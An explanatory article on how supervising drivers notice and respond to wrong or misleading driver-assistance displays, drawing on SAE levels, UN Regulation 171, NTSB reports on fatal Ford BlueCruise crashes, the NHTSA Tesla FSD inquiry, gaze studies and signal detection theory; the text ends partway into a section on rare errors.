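# How supervising drivers detect and respond to misleading driver-assistance displays

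## The supervising driver and the driver-assistance display

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate on their own for long stretches of road. The person behind the wheel is then a supervising driver, who watches and remains responsible for stepping in when the car errs. Much of what the driver knows about the system comes from a driver-assistance display, which is any screen, instrument, light or projected image showing what the system is doing, detects or plans. The display can be wrong, incomplete, frozen or easy to misread. It is misleading when it would give an attentive driver a false belief about the car, the system or the road, by what it shows or by what it leaves out.

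These systems are no longer a niche product. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) reports that 1.2 million cars on the road have BlueCruise, the company's hands-free highway system. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, investigate how well drivers catch the errors of such systems. Few of their experiments have deliberately shown drivers a wrong display, so much of the evidence comes from related work on automation that fails without warning or on drivers' responses to alarms.

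### Who has to watch the road

The levels of driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to who does which part of the driving. It separates steering and controlling the car's speed from detecting and responding to objects and events.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the system moves the car and the driver must watch the road at all times. A Level 2 system recognises some objects, such as a car it is following, but SAE International says the driver has to supervise because there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system also detects and responds to events. The person in the driver's seat may look away, but must resume driving when the car signals them to take back control, which is called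 a takeover request. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request."

At Level 3, responsibility for knowing the system's limits also moves from the driver to the system. The system must recognise when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and give the driver enough time to respond. SAE International does not expect this of Level 2 systems. It still expects a Level 3 driver to react to an evident breakage, such as a failed suspension part, when the system issues no request to take over.

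A driver-assistance system stays at the same automation level when the driver lets go of the wheel. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, uses SAE's wording to tell consumers that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving, and Ford plans to introduce eyes-off highway driving in 2028. A driver who mistakes a hands-free system for an eyes-off system, or the reverse, has mode confusion, which means believing that a system is in a different state from its actual one.

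### What the display shows

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs the approval of Level 2 systems in countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle rules. Its 2024 text, to which the United Nations (2025) has since notified amendments, requires the car to inform the driver whether the system is active or on stand-by, which manoeuvres are under way or coming, and what the driver has to do. The car must also report failures and operating limits that the system has detected. These requirements do not include a picture of the surrounding traffic, but manufacturers often add one. Current displays carry some or all of the following.

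- Whether the system is on. Ford turns the instrument cluster blue. Chevrolet lights an icon and a bar on the steering wheel green, and tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel until the bar is lit. The UN rules require an indication that drivers can clearly distinguish from that of any higher-level system in the same car.
- The set speed, which the car will hold when nothing slower is in front. In Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, it appears on the gauge beside a vehicle icon and bars for the following distance. The UN rules also require a continuous display of the speed limit as the system has determined it, which may differ from the one on the sign.
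- The detected lead vehicle. In its 2025 Qashqai manual, Nissan describes an indicator that appears, along with a green vehicle icon, when the system detects a vehicle in the lane ahead.
- Lane lines, which typically disappear when the cameras can no longer pick out the markings on the road.
- Surrounding traffic. The Model S edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a moving picture of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and kerbs, with highlighting on the objects to which the system is currently giving priority.
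- The planned path, a blue line in the Model X edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.
- Attention reminders, which appear when a camera or a sensor in the wheel suggests that the driver has stopped watching or let go.
- Takeover requests. Ford's reads "RESUME CONTROL" and comes with audible tones; Tesla's reads "Take over immediately" and comes with a chime.

Tesla cautions that its picture may not include everything the system takes into account. On any display of this sort, the picture can differ from the system's internal model of the road, and both can differ from the road itself. The driver can see the road and the picture but not the model.

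### Checking the display against the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, describes an everyday case in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). The car in front goes over the crest of a hill, the radar loses it, and its icon vanishes from the display. The driver behind may still plainly see it. Nissan says that when its system no longer detects a vehicle ahead, the indicator turns off and the car gradually accelerates to the set speed. Kia warns in *Smart Cruise Control Display and Control* that the acceleration may be sudden.

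An example gives a sense of the time available. Suppose the lead car is travelling at 80 km/h and the car behind is following at a two-second gap, or about 44 metres, with its set speed at 100 km/h. If the following car accelerates at a gentle 1 m/s² and then holds 100 km/h, it will hit the lead car after roughly eleven seconds.

The driver can catch the discrepancy most directly by looking through the windscreen and seeing a car that the display does not show. The driver may also feel their own car speed up when it should be holding back, or see the speedometer climb towards the set speed. Drivers generally discover a wrong display in one of these ways, by comparing it with the road, the car's motion or another instrument.

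The car's motion also helps the driver interpret an ambiguous display. If the icon for the lead car vanishes and the driver's car speeds up, the system has probably lost the lead car. If the icon vanishes but the driver's car keeps slowing and accelerating with the traffic in front, the system is probably still tracking the lead car and only the display is at fault. An icon that stays lit after the radar has lost the lead car is worse than either failure, because nothing on the screen changes.

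If the icon disappears because the radar has lost the car ahead, the display is correctly showing the system's state. But a driver who takes the missing icon to mean that the road ahead is clear will be misled. A 2008 Cadillac manual, reposted on ManualsOnline as *Approaching and Following a Vehicle*, explains that when the symbol is absent, the cruise control will not respond to vehicles the driver may see ahead.

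Drivers do not seem to find these displays easy to interpret. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a Level 2 car, and asked them what its speed control and lane centring were doing and, if a feature was inactive, why. Half had first received a short orientation on the icons. Almost everyone could tell when the system had detected a car ahead or adjusted its speed. Most struggled when the system had not detected a car because it was still out of range, and the orientation did not help. It did help with lane centring. Most untrained volunteers could not tell when it was inactive, while many trained ones could, though they often could not explain why it was inactive. The study tested only understanding. The volunteers were not driving, so it does not show whether they would have braked.

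Comparing the display with the road also requires the driver to look away from the road. The UN rules require the car to give the driver enough information to supervise the system, but they do not count the dashboard as an area relevant to the driving task when the car monitors the driver's attention. Above 10 km/h, if the driver looks away from the relevant areas for five seconds, the car must request that they look back.

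How drivers divide their gaze probably depends on what else they have to do. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a Level 3 simulator with no side task. The share of time drivers spent looking at a tablet display was about 1.6 times as high under automation as in manual driving, while the share spent on the view outside did not differ reliably. Drivers gave the speedometer only a third as much attention under automation, which matters if they are to use it as a cross-check. Cai and colleagues contrast their set-up with earlier work by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers did other tasks. Those drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road under automation, against 75.4% when driving manually.

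### Failures without a warning

The system may not sound an alarm on the hill. In a silent failure, the system fails to handle a situation and gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent failure in a Level 2 system as one where the system has not detected the hazard, or has planned a path that conflicts with it, and issues no takeover request. GMC tells users of its hands-free system to be ready to take control "even in the absence of prompts". The UN rules require the system to report the limits it detects. The manufacturer must document any limits the system cannot detect and justify them to the approval authority, but this is of little help to the driver at the moment of failure. The display may still show signs of a silent failure, such as the icon going out, though this is a much weaker clue than a chime.

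The driver then has to take over, meaning resume control by steering, braking or switching the system off. Researchers need a more precise definition. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover once the participant had turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pushed the brake pedal past 10% of its travel, so hovering a foot over the brake did not count.

Situation awareness is the step between the system's failure and the driver's takeover. Wang and colleagues adopt the usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A driver on the hill who sees both the lead car and the empty space on the display has reached the first level. A driver who realises that the system has lost track of the lead car has reached the second. At the third, the driver expects their own car to speed up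 and close the gap, and can brake before it does.

### From looking to acting

Wang and colleagues assume, in line with older models of driving, that drivers must perceive a situation, understand it and predict what will happen next before they can choose an action and carry it out. For misleading displays, it is useful to divide the sequence slightly differently, into looking, noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Looking and noticing are separate steps because a driver can look at a display without noticing that anything is wrong.

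The driver on the hill has to look at the display and at the road within a few seconds of each other. Noticing means registering that the two disagree, which depends on how well the driver can tell when there is an error and how much evidence the driver demands. Interpreting means working out what the mismatch means, and most of the IIHS volunteers went wrong at this step. Deciding means choosing whether to brake, steer, switch the system off or wait to see whether the icon comes back. Waiting can be reasonable, since icons do drop out briefly, but it uses up some of the eleven seconds. Acting means moving a hand or foot, and the movement has to be soon enough and hard enough.

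Experiments tend to capture one or two of these steps. Cai and colleagues measured looking, IIHS measured interpreting, and Wang and colleagues measured acting and gave drivers a questionnaire on situation awareness after each event. Inferring one step from another is risky. A driver may brake because the gap is shrinking without having glanced at the display, so a takeover doesn't prove that the driver noticed a wrong icon. A driver may also see that the icon has gone, judge that the car will cope, and do nothing.

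### Where researchers test drivers

In a simulator, researchers can safely stage the same near-collision with the same false icon for every participant. But participants know they are not in danger, and many simulators reproduce acceleration weakly or not at all, which removes one of the main clues on the hill. A test track provides a real car and real motion, but the surroundings are sparse and participants may well suspect that something is coming. Studies on public roads capture ordinary habits, but researchers cannot safely introduce a dangerous display error there and have to wait for failures that may be rare. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human drives a car that the participant believes is automated. If the participant believes this, researchers can test systems that do not exist yet, but a competent human driver will not naturally make a machine's mistakes.

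Wang and colleagues combined two of these methods. Experimenters drove the routes by hand in a simulated town, recorded the runs, and played them back to 48 participants in a moving simulator cabin as if a Level 2 system were driving. Every participant therefore faced the same failures. But playback paused when a participant took over, so the experiment measured when the takeover began, not whether the manoeuvre would have avoided a crash. The participants had also practised on one silent failure, which probably made them more watchful than an owner driving to work.

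## How a display comes to mislead, and what should prevent it

A driver-assistance display is the last step in a process. Cameras and radars collect signals, perception software identifies objects and lane lines in them, a planner picks a speed and a path, display software draws some of the result, and a screen shows it. An error at any step can give the driver a false belief. Where the error occurs also determines whether the car itself will drive wrongly and which clues the driver still has to detect the error.

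### From sensor to screen

The Ford Mustang Mach-E is a well-documented example because drivers using its hands-free BlueCruise system had two fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the car's five radars, forward-facing camera, and detailed map from an outside supplier. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. Low sun can wash out a camera image, a hill crest can hide a car from the radar, and a map can go out of date.

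Perception software combines the inputs and estimates what is there, where it is and whether it is moving. It also attaches a confidence score. On the Mach-E the score runs from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. A high threshold keeps the car from braking hard for a road sign, but it also makes the car ignore some real obstacles.

The planner can then ignore an object that the perception software has detected. Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow down for detected stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h). A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford told NTSB that at long range the sensors are more likely to mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and that sudden braking without cause endangers surrounding traffic. If a display showed such a vehicle, it would be accurate,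 but the driver would still be wrong to expect the car to brake.

Wang and colleagues used windscreen overlays to show this difference between perception and planning in their simulator study. One overlay drew boxes around the pedestrians the simulated system had detected, leaving any it missed unboxed, and the other drew the planned path in green, even through a hazard when the plan was at fault. Drivers who had both overlays could, in principle, see a path crossing an unboxed pedestrian and work out that the car would not stop.

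Display software can add errors of its own. It receives messages from the car's other computers, selects what to draw and chooses the icons, so it can work from an old message or pick the wrong symbol. Designers also leave some information out deliberately. Wang and colleagues omitted numerical confidence scores from their boxes to avoid overloading drivers, so a barely detected car looked the same as one detected with certainty. The screen itself can also freeze or go dark.

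The important point in this chain for the driver is the split after perception, where one branch leads towards the steering and brakes and the other to the display. A fault before the split affects both branches, so the car acts on the same mistake it shows, while a fault in the display branch affects only the picture. The branches are not fully separate, since they may share a computer or power supply, but the split explains most of the differences between the five cases below.

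| Case | Does the car drive wrongly too? | What the driver can still notice |
|---|---|---|
| The display faithfully shows a mistaken perception | Usually | The road contradicts the picture |
| The display omits a loss of capability | Yes, once the situation calls for the missing ability | Conditions that would hamper the sensors, such as glare |
| The display is frozen, late or blank | Usually not | A dark screen, or readings that do not follow the car's motion |
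| Someone has tampered with the data | It depends on which data | The road, and instruments that use other data |
| The display is correct but the driver misreads it | No | The car does something the driver did not expect |

### A faithful picture of a mistaken perception

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The sensor readings that NTSB recovered from the last two seconds before impact began with one moving vehicle, 71 metres ahead and almost 5 metres to the right. They contained no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, then a stationary one at 0.4 seconds, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. Yet an image from the Mach-E's forward camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra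 about 30 metres ahead with what looks like a person beside it.

The system logged its state as "hands-free" throughout, with no warnings. The car requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second, and the NTSB could not determine whether the driver received it. The recorders stored modes, alerts and sensor readings but not what the instrument panel showed. However, a lead-vehicle icon based on those readings would have shown an empty lane.

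The Mach-E held between 70.9 and 72.4 mph for the last five seconds, so the driver could feel no change in motion, whereas the car on the hill speeds up when its radar loses the car ahead. The Mach-E's display and behaviour agreed, and only the view through the windscreen contradicted them. The stopped cars were visible even in the dark. The driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Mach-E had seen them and swerved round them, although she then lost control and hit a barrier.

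The crash doesn't show that the display would have fooled an attentive driver. NTSB attributes the crash to the driver's failure to respond, which it blames on alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. It says the driver was distracted because they relied too much on BlueCruise and misused it. The driver's speeding also contributed, as did Ford's decision to let the system run that far above the speed limit.

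A wrong speed limit is a more everyday example of a mistaken input. Ford's map gave a limit of 55 mph for the Philadelphia work zone, where signs showed 45. When the Mach-E's camera reads a sign that disagrees with the map, the speed-limit function is designed to use the camera's reading. None of the car's recorders store the limit it selected, so nobody can tell which figure the system was using. A driver can check a displayed limit against the next sign, which makes this one of the easier errors to catch.

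Ordinary fault detection does not help when nothing is broken. In Philadelphia, the variables that monitor the forward camera for blockage and similar problems were all normal. The relevant engineering standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers dangers from a system that works as designed but whose design cannot cope with some situation. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), a report for the Dutch road authority by van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, explains this with the example of a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual lighting because its developers did not anticipate it. Under the standard, developers search for such triggering conditions and then improve the system or restrict where it can operate.

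That work, done before the car is sold, can make misses rarer, but it does not warn the driver when one of the remaining misses occurs. Ford told NTSB that it did not expect current camera-and-radar emergency braking to detect a stopped car with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. A recently issued US federal standard covers that combination of conditions, so later cars should do better.

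### A loss of capability that the display omits

A system can also lose an ability without any change to the display. For example, a camera's range might fall from 150 metres to 30 while the screen looks the same. To prevent this, manufacturers program the car to monitor its sensors and warn the driver when they deteriorate. This safeguard is the subject of the largest current inquiry into information that driver-assistance systems don't give drivers.

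When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when its cameras were performing poorly. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is now examining that software. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or murky air. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. A driver who looked at the screen would have seen no useful warning and, presumably, no sign of the vehicle ahead.

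The remaining clue is the weather. A driver squinting into a low sun has reason to suspect that the glare is affecting the camera too. But drawing that inference requires the driver to know that the system depends on cameras and to distrust a display that looks normal. The clue is also absent when the problem affects only the camera, such as dirt on the lens.

Tesla began work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. The company has since described a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA wrote in its summary closing the preliminary phase that it did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that it has undercounted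 the crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that precedes any decision to seek a recall. It covers about 3.2 million cars and six more recent incidents that may be related. It appears that by late 2026 there had been no recall and NHTSA had not closed the analysis. The agency has raised a concern about the warning software but has not yet concluded that it is defective.

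The UN rules for partial automation show how hard it is to close this gap by regulation. They require the car to indicate when the system is active, which UNECE defines as when the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. A system that is failing to perceive the road but has not detected the failure can therefore still count as active. Its indicator correctly shows the system's assessment of itself, but misleads a driver who takes it as an assessment of the road.

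Some losses of capability are built into the design. The Mach-E's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and the owner's manual does not mention this. The panel icons that NTSB describes show whether the driver must keep hands on the wheel, but not whether the car will brake for a stopped vehicle at its current speed. The car already measures its speed, so it needs no complex self-diagnosis to detect this loss. Ford could state the limit in the manual or show it on the panel.

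### A frozen, late or blank display

A blank screen is alarming but doesn't mislead the driver, who can see at once that something is wrong. A frozen screen can look like a working one, especially on a steady motorway drive, when little on the screen would be changing anyway. A delayed picture is even harder to recognise. If a car is closing on stopped traffic at 20 metres per second and the picture is half a second behind, the traffic is 10 metres nearer than it looks on the screen.

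The car may continue to drive perfectly well, because the fault usually lies after the point where the display's data splits from the data used to drive the car. The driver cannot be sure of that from the seat. The car's motion can reveal a frozen display, for example when the speed reading stays at 100 while the car slows, or the lane picture stays straight through a bend.

A failed panel can also keep warnings from reaching the driver. On the Mach-E, a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds normally gets a message on the instrument panel and a chime. If the driver is looking at the panel, the message appears first and the chime follows three seconds later. If the panel had frozen and BlueCruise had stayed on, a driver looking at it would therefore have heard no warning for eight seconds. At 70 mph, the car covers 250 metres in that time.

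Failures of this kind fall under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics. Developers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating determines how rigorous the safeguards must be, so a false speed reading warrants more protection than a false song title.

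Protection typically starts with the messages sent to the display. Each carries a running number and a checksum, a short code computed from the message's contents. If the code does not match the contents, the display software discards the message. If the running number stops advancing, or no message arrives in time, the software treats the data as stale.

These checks cannot show that the right picture reached the screen, so engineers may add another at the display end. A separate monitor reads back the part of the image where a symbol such as a brake warning should be, computes a code from those pixels and compares it with the code for the correct symbol. To detect a frozen image, the display software can change a small hidden element in every frame, and the monitor reports a fault if that element stops changing. Comparing consecutive frames would not work, because the picture in a car waiting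 at a red light may correctly stay the same for a minute.

When a check fails, the system usually blanks the affected area or replaces it with a fault message, if possible with a sound, because drivers are more likely to notice a blank display than a frozen one. All of these checks compare the screen with the data the car's computers sent to it. If the perception software has missed a stopped car, the display will show an empty lane and still pass every check.

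### Data that someone has tampered with

Tampering can look like any of the other failures. Altering only the data sent to the screen doesn't affect how the car drives, but interfering with the sensors or the driving software does, and the display may then accurately show the result.

Accidental faults tend to look odd to the driver, whereas an attacker can choose false information because it looks plausible. Comparing two parts of the dashboard is a weak test if both use the same altered data. The driver can also compare the display with the road and with their own sense of the car speeding up or turning, which the attacker cannot alter.

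A checksum gives little protection against deliberate tampering, because someone who can alter a message may also be able to compute a matching checksum. Manufacturers instead use cryptographic authentication, which requires a secret key to produce a valid code. They also separate the driving computers from those with outside connections, and have the car reject software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. UN Regulation No 155 requires manufacturers to run a cyber security management system, through which they identify such risks, deal with them and watch for attacks on cars already sold.

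These defences need maintenance for as long as the car is in use, but its manufacturer may go out of business first. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a paper that Germany submitted to a UN working group in May 2026. The paper raises the question of what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer closes and can no longer meet its obligations for cars on the road.

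### A correct display that the driver misreads

Van der Ploeg and colleagues trace mode confusion to three sources: misperceiving what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, and not understanding the safety implications of how it works. A driver may think a sound or symbol means that the car has detected a particular cyclist when it has not. Another may know that the system steers and brakes but not realise that it cannot handle a complicated merge.

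Checking a display against the car's motion can still mislead a driver. In one of their examples, a car on adaptive cruise control slows down on an incline, and the driver concludes that it is responding to the traffic ahead. The display may be correct, but the driver has wrongly linked it to the car's slowing and now trusts the car to deal with traffic that it may not have detected.

Frequent mode changes make mistakes more likely. In Philadelphia, according to the NTSB, BlueCruise went from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-required and hands-free in less than half a minute. The word "standby" also has more than one meaning. In Ford's data, it means the driver can switch the system on. UNECE uses "stand-by" for any system that is on but not assisting, including one that cannot start because it is outside its operating limits. A driver who learned the word in one car could misunderstand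 it in another. The UN text notes the need for a common standard for messages and signals across manufacturers.

On the trip that ended in the other fatal crash, in San Antonio, the Mach-E twice dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode and showed a message to hold the wheel. Both times the system detected the driver's hands within two seconds, so the driver evidently understood a plain instruction. But no icon on the panel would have taught the driver that a car in hands-free mode might not brake for a stopped one.

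The car does what the display indicates in these cases, so technical monitoring finds no fault. The safeguards are clearer design, trials with ordinary drivers, and instruction. SOTIF analysis can help because it covers foreseeable misuse. The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering human-factors checks as part of vehicle approval and asked whether SOTIF analysis could be used for them. The UN rules regulate the educational material that manufacturers must provide and advise against marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading. But according to the UN rules themselves, no approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

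### Monitoring the driver, and the changing UN rules

Since none of these safeguards catches every misleading display, regulators try, as a last resort, to keep the driver's attention on the road. UN Regulation No 171, which came into force on 22 September 2024, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both. If the driver does not respond to its warnings, the car must come to a stop. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task.

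The Ford crashes show how much inattention driver monitoring can miss. They happened in the United States, where Regulation 171 does not apply and, as the NTSB points out, there are no federal performance requirements for driver monitoring. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had received two alerts to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He looked for much longer at the centre screen, where the navigation directions would have been. The monitoring system classed him as attentive. Ford had set its five-second timer to restart whenever the camera detected the driver looking ahead for as little as 0.2 seconds.

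In Philadelphia, the monitoring camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but its only photograph shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held up in front of it.

In its final report, published on 31 March 2026, NTSB recommends that Ford detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones held in the line of sight. It also recommends that NHTSA require Level 2 cars to record system faults and the alerts they give drivers. Investigators may currently be unable to reconstruct what a car detected, let alone what it displayed. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored the sensor readings saved nothing. NTSB cannot impose the changes it recommends. WardsAuto notes that NHTSA's defects office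 has opened its own investigation.

The UN rules are changing quickly. A first series of amendments is already in place, and a supplement to it gives national authorities guidance on sharing information about incidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). In June 2026 the countries that apply the rules adopted a second series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. It strengthens the driver-monitoring provisions and extends hands-off driving and the manoeuvres that a car may start by itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the better monitoring but had reservations about the extensions because they might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

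The second series is probably not yet in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) lists a provisional start date of 2 October for amendments to other UN vehicle rules that passed in March 2026. With the same interval, the second series would take effect in January 2027.

More changes were under review in spring 2026. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars approved under the first series omit prompts to hold the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways. It would also clarify how a system must detect that it has reached its limits. A British proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to describe what the car does if it detects that the driver is disengaged during a manoeuvre. As the rules require less hands-on driving, supervision depends more on where drivers look and whether they understand what they see.

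## How a driver notices that the display and the road disagree

Drivers cannot look closely at the road and the display at the same time, so they glance back and forth, comparing what they see on one with what they remember of the other. Drivers who rarely glance at the display make few comparisons, and even those who glance often will miss a difference unless they have some idea of what to expect.

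### Where drivers look

Suppose a driver glances at the display once every ten seconds. If the icon for the lead car disappears for four seconds and comes back, the driver has a 40% chance of glancing at the display while it is gone. If the icon stays off, the driver will see that it is missing after five seconds on average and ten at worst. In the earlier example, where the car loses the lead car over the crest of a hill, the driver has about eleven seconds before a collision, so a late glance could use up nearly all of that time.

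Real glances are less regular, and automation changes them. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in ordinary highway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and fewer of those glances were related to driving. The drop in driving-related glances probably matters more for catching a wrong display, because a driver looking at a phone isn't checking the display against the road.

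Drivers also look at the central touchscreen for longer when the car is steering and controlling its speed. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reports that the average glance lasted 0.45 seconds longer than in manual driving. The probability of a glance longer than two seconds rose by 263%, and the paper cites an earlier study that put the rise at 425%. At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in two seconds. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers who were supposed to be supervising looked away for up to 40 seconds when the car gave no reminders. Letting go of the wheel may further reduce attention to the road. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers' gaze scatters more in hands-off Level 2 driving, with fewer glances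 at the places that matter for safety.

People who watch the road less also seem to miss more of what the car shows them. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 29 participants side tasks, issued takeover requests on different displays, and then grouped the participants by how long they had looked at the road. The 14 who looked longer missed four requests in total, while the other 15 missed 14 requests, 12 of them on a head-down display, which sits below the driver's view of the road. Because the groups were formed afterwards, the result cannot show that looking away caused the misses, but it suggests that a driver can overlook even a correct message that asks for action.

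Drivers look at the instruments when they know something is happening. Cai and colleagues cite a finding by Pipkorn and colleagues that the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40% after a takeover request, then fell below 30% once drivers were in manual control again. A misleading display could do a lot of harm just after the request, because the driver is consulting it to find out what is wrong. In a silent failure, there is no takeover request to prompt the driver to check the instruments.

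### What drivers expect to see

A driver who glances at the display will notice a discrepancy only if they know what it should be showing. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) argue that a driver's "perceptual set" shapes what they notice and what they disregard. This psychological term means a readiness to perceive things in a particular way, which people acquire from experience, beliefs and context. A driver who believes the car is tracking the lorry ahead may glance at the panel, see a familiar general pattern of colours, and not notice that the lorry's icon is missing.

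Drivers disagree about who controls a partially automated car's speed after they turn the steering wheel. In an online survey reported in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024), about 46% said the driver would and 54% said the car would. They agreed much more about braking, after which 87% thought the driver would control the speed. The right answer depends on the car, but if drivers are split almost evenly about steering, many will find a correct indicator surprising or a wrong one normal.

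Drivers do not immediately suspect a fault when the display and the road disagree, because most mismatches have ordinary causes. The lead car may still be out of range, or its icon may lag slightly behind the radar. Each time a missing icon reappears, the driver learns that such gaps are harmless.

### Missing and added items

If a display shows a car that does not exist, the driver can check with one look at that part of the road. When the display omits a real car, nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the driver has to pick out a vehicle on the road and see whether the screen shows it. On a busy motorway there may be a dozen vehicles in view, and many displays show only the one ahead. An omission is also harder to notice from the way the car drives, because a false obstacle may make the car brake, whereas a missed one may cause no change until it is close.

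I have found no driving experiment that compares missing with added items directly, but two studies come near to it.

In the Mercedes study that IIHS summarised, most viewers struggled when the cruise control had not yet detected a vehicle ahead. The car icon on that display is green when the system has detected one and grey when it has not. The icon is grey both when the road is empty and when the radar has yet to pick up a car that the driver can plainly see, so the driver has to work out why it is grey.

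The other evidence comes from a test-track study, *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* (Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland, 2011). Twelve Jaguar employees drove a car with a prototype adaptive cruise control that could bring it to a complete stop. The system controlled only speed (Level 1), so the participants steered. They followed another car round the track and called out whenever the system gained or lost a target, or their own car braked or accelerated. The table gives the time from each event to the spoken report.

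| Event | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| System gains a target on a bend | 2.25 s | 3.98 s | 5.39 s |
| System loses its target on a bend | 2.25 s | 9.17 s | 20.09 s |
| Own car brakes in slow traffic | 1.70 s | 2.43 s | 2.66 s |
| Own car accelerates in slow traffic | 3.03 s | 4.38 s | 4.99 s |

The typical driver reported a lost target as quickly as a gained one, but the slowest reports of a loss took far longer. Stanton and colleagues did not test this difference, and with 12 drivers and three displays, the slow times come from only a handful of reports. Even though the participants had been told to watch for such changes, a few of them would have used up the eleven seconds available on the hill. The participants were also slower to report acceleration than braking, which matters because a car that loses its target tends to speed up.

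### Sensitivity and criterion

A driver may miss a wrong display because it is hard to tell from a correct one. Or the driver may notice something odd but want more evidence before concluding that the display is wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out signals from noise, is used to measure separately how well the driver can tell the two kinds of display apart and how much evidence the driver requires.

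In signal detection theory, each check of the display gives the driver some amount of evidence that it is wrong. The amount varies from check to check, following one bell curve when the display is correct and another, centred on a higher value, when it is wrong. The driver suspects an error whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

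Researchers estimate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong displays that the driver identifies as wrong. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct displays that the driver judges to be wrong.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A driver with a d' of 0 is guessing. A positive c means the driver is reluctant to suspect an error, and a negative c means the driver suspects one readily.

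In an invented example, a driver has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, d' is about 2.17 and c is about 0.56. This driver distinguishes wrong displays from correct ones quite well and is somewhat reluctant to suspect an error.

### When errors are rare

Now suppose that the display is wrong in only one check in 1,000. Over 100,000 checks, the same driver would produce these results.

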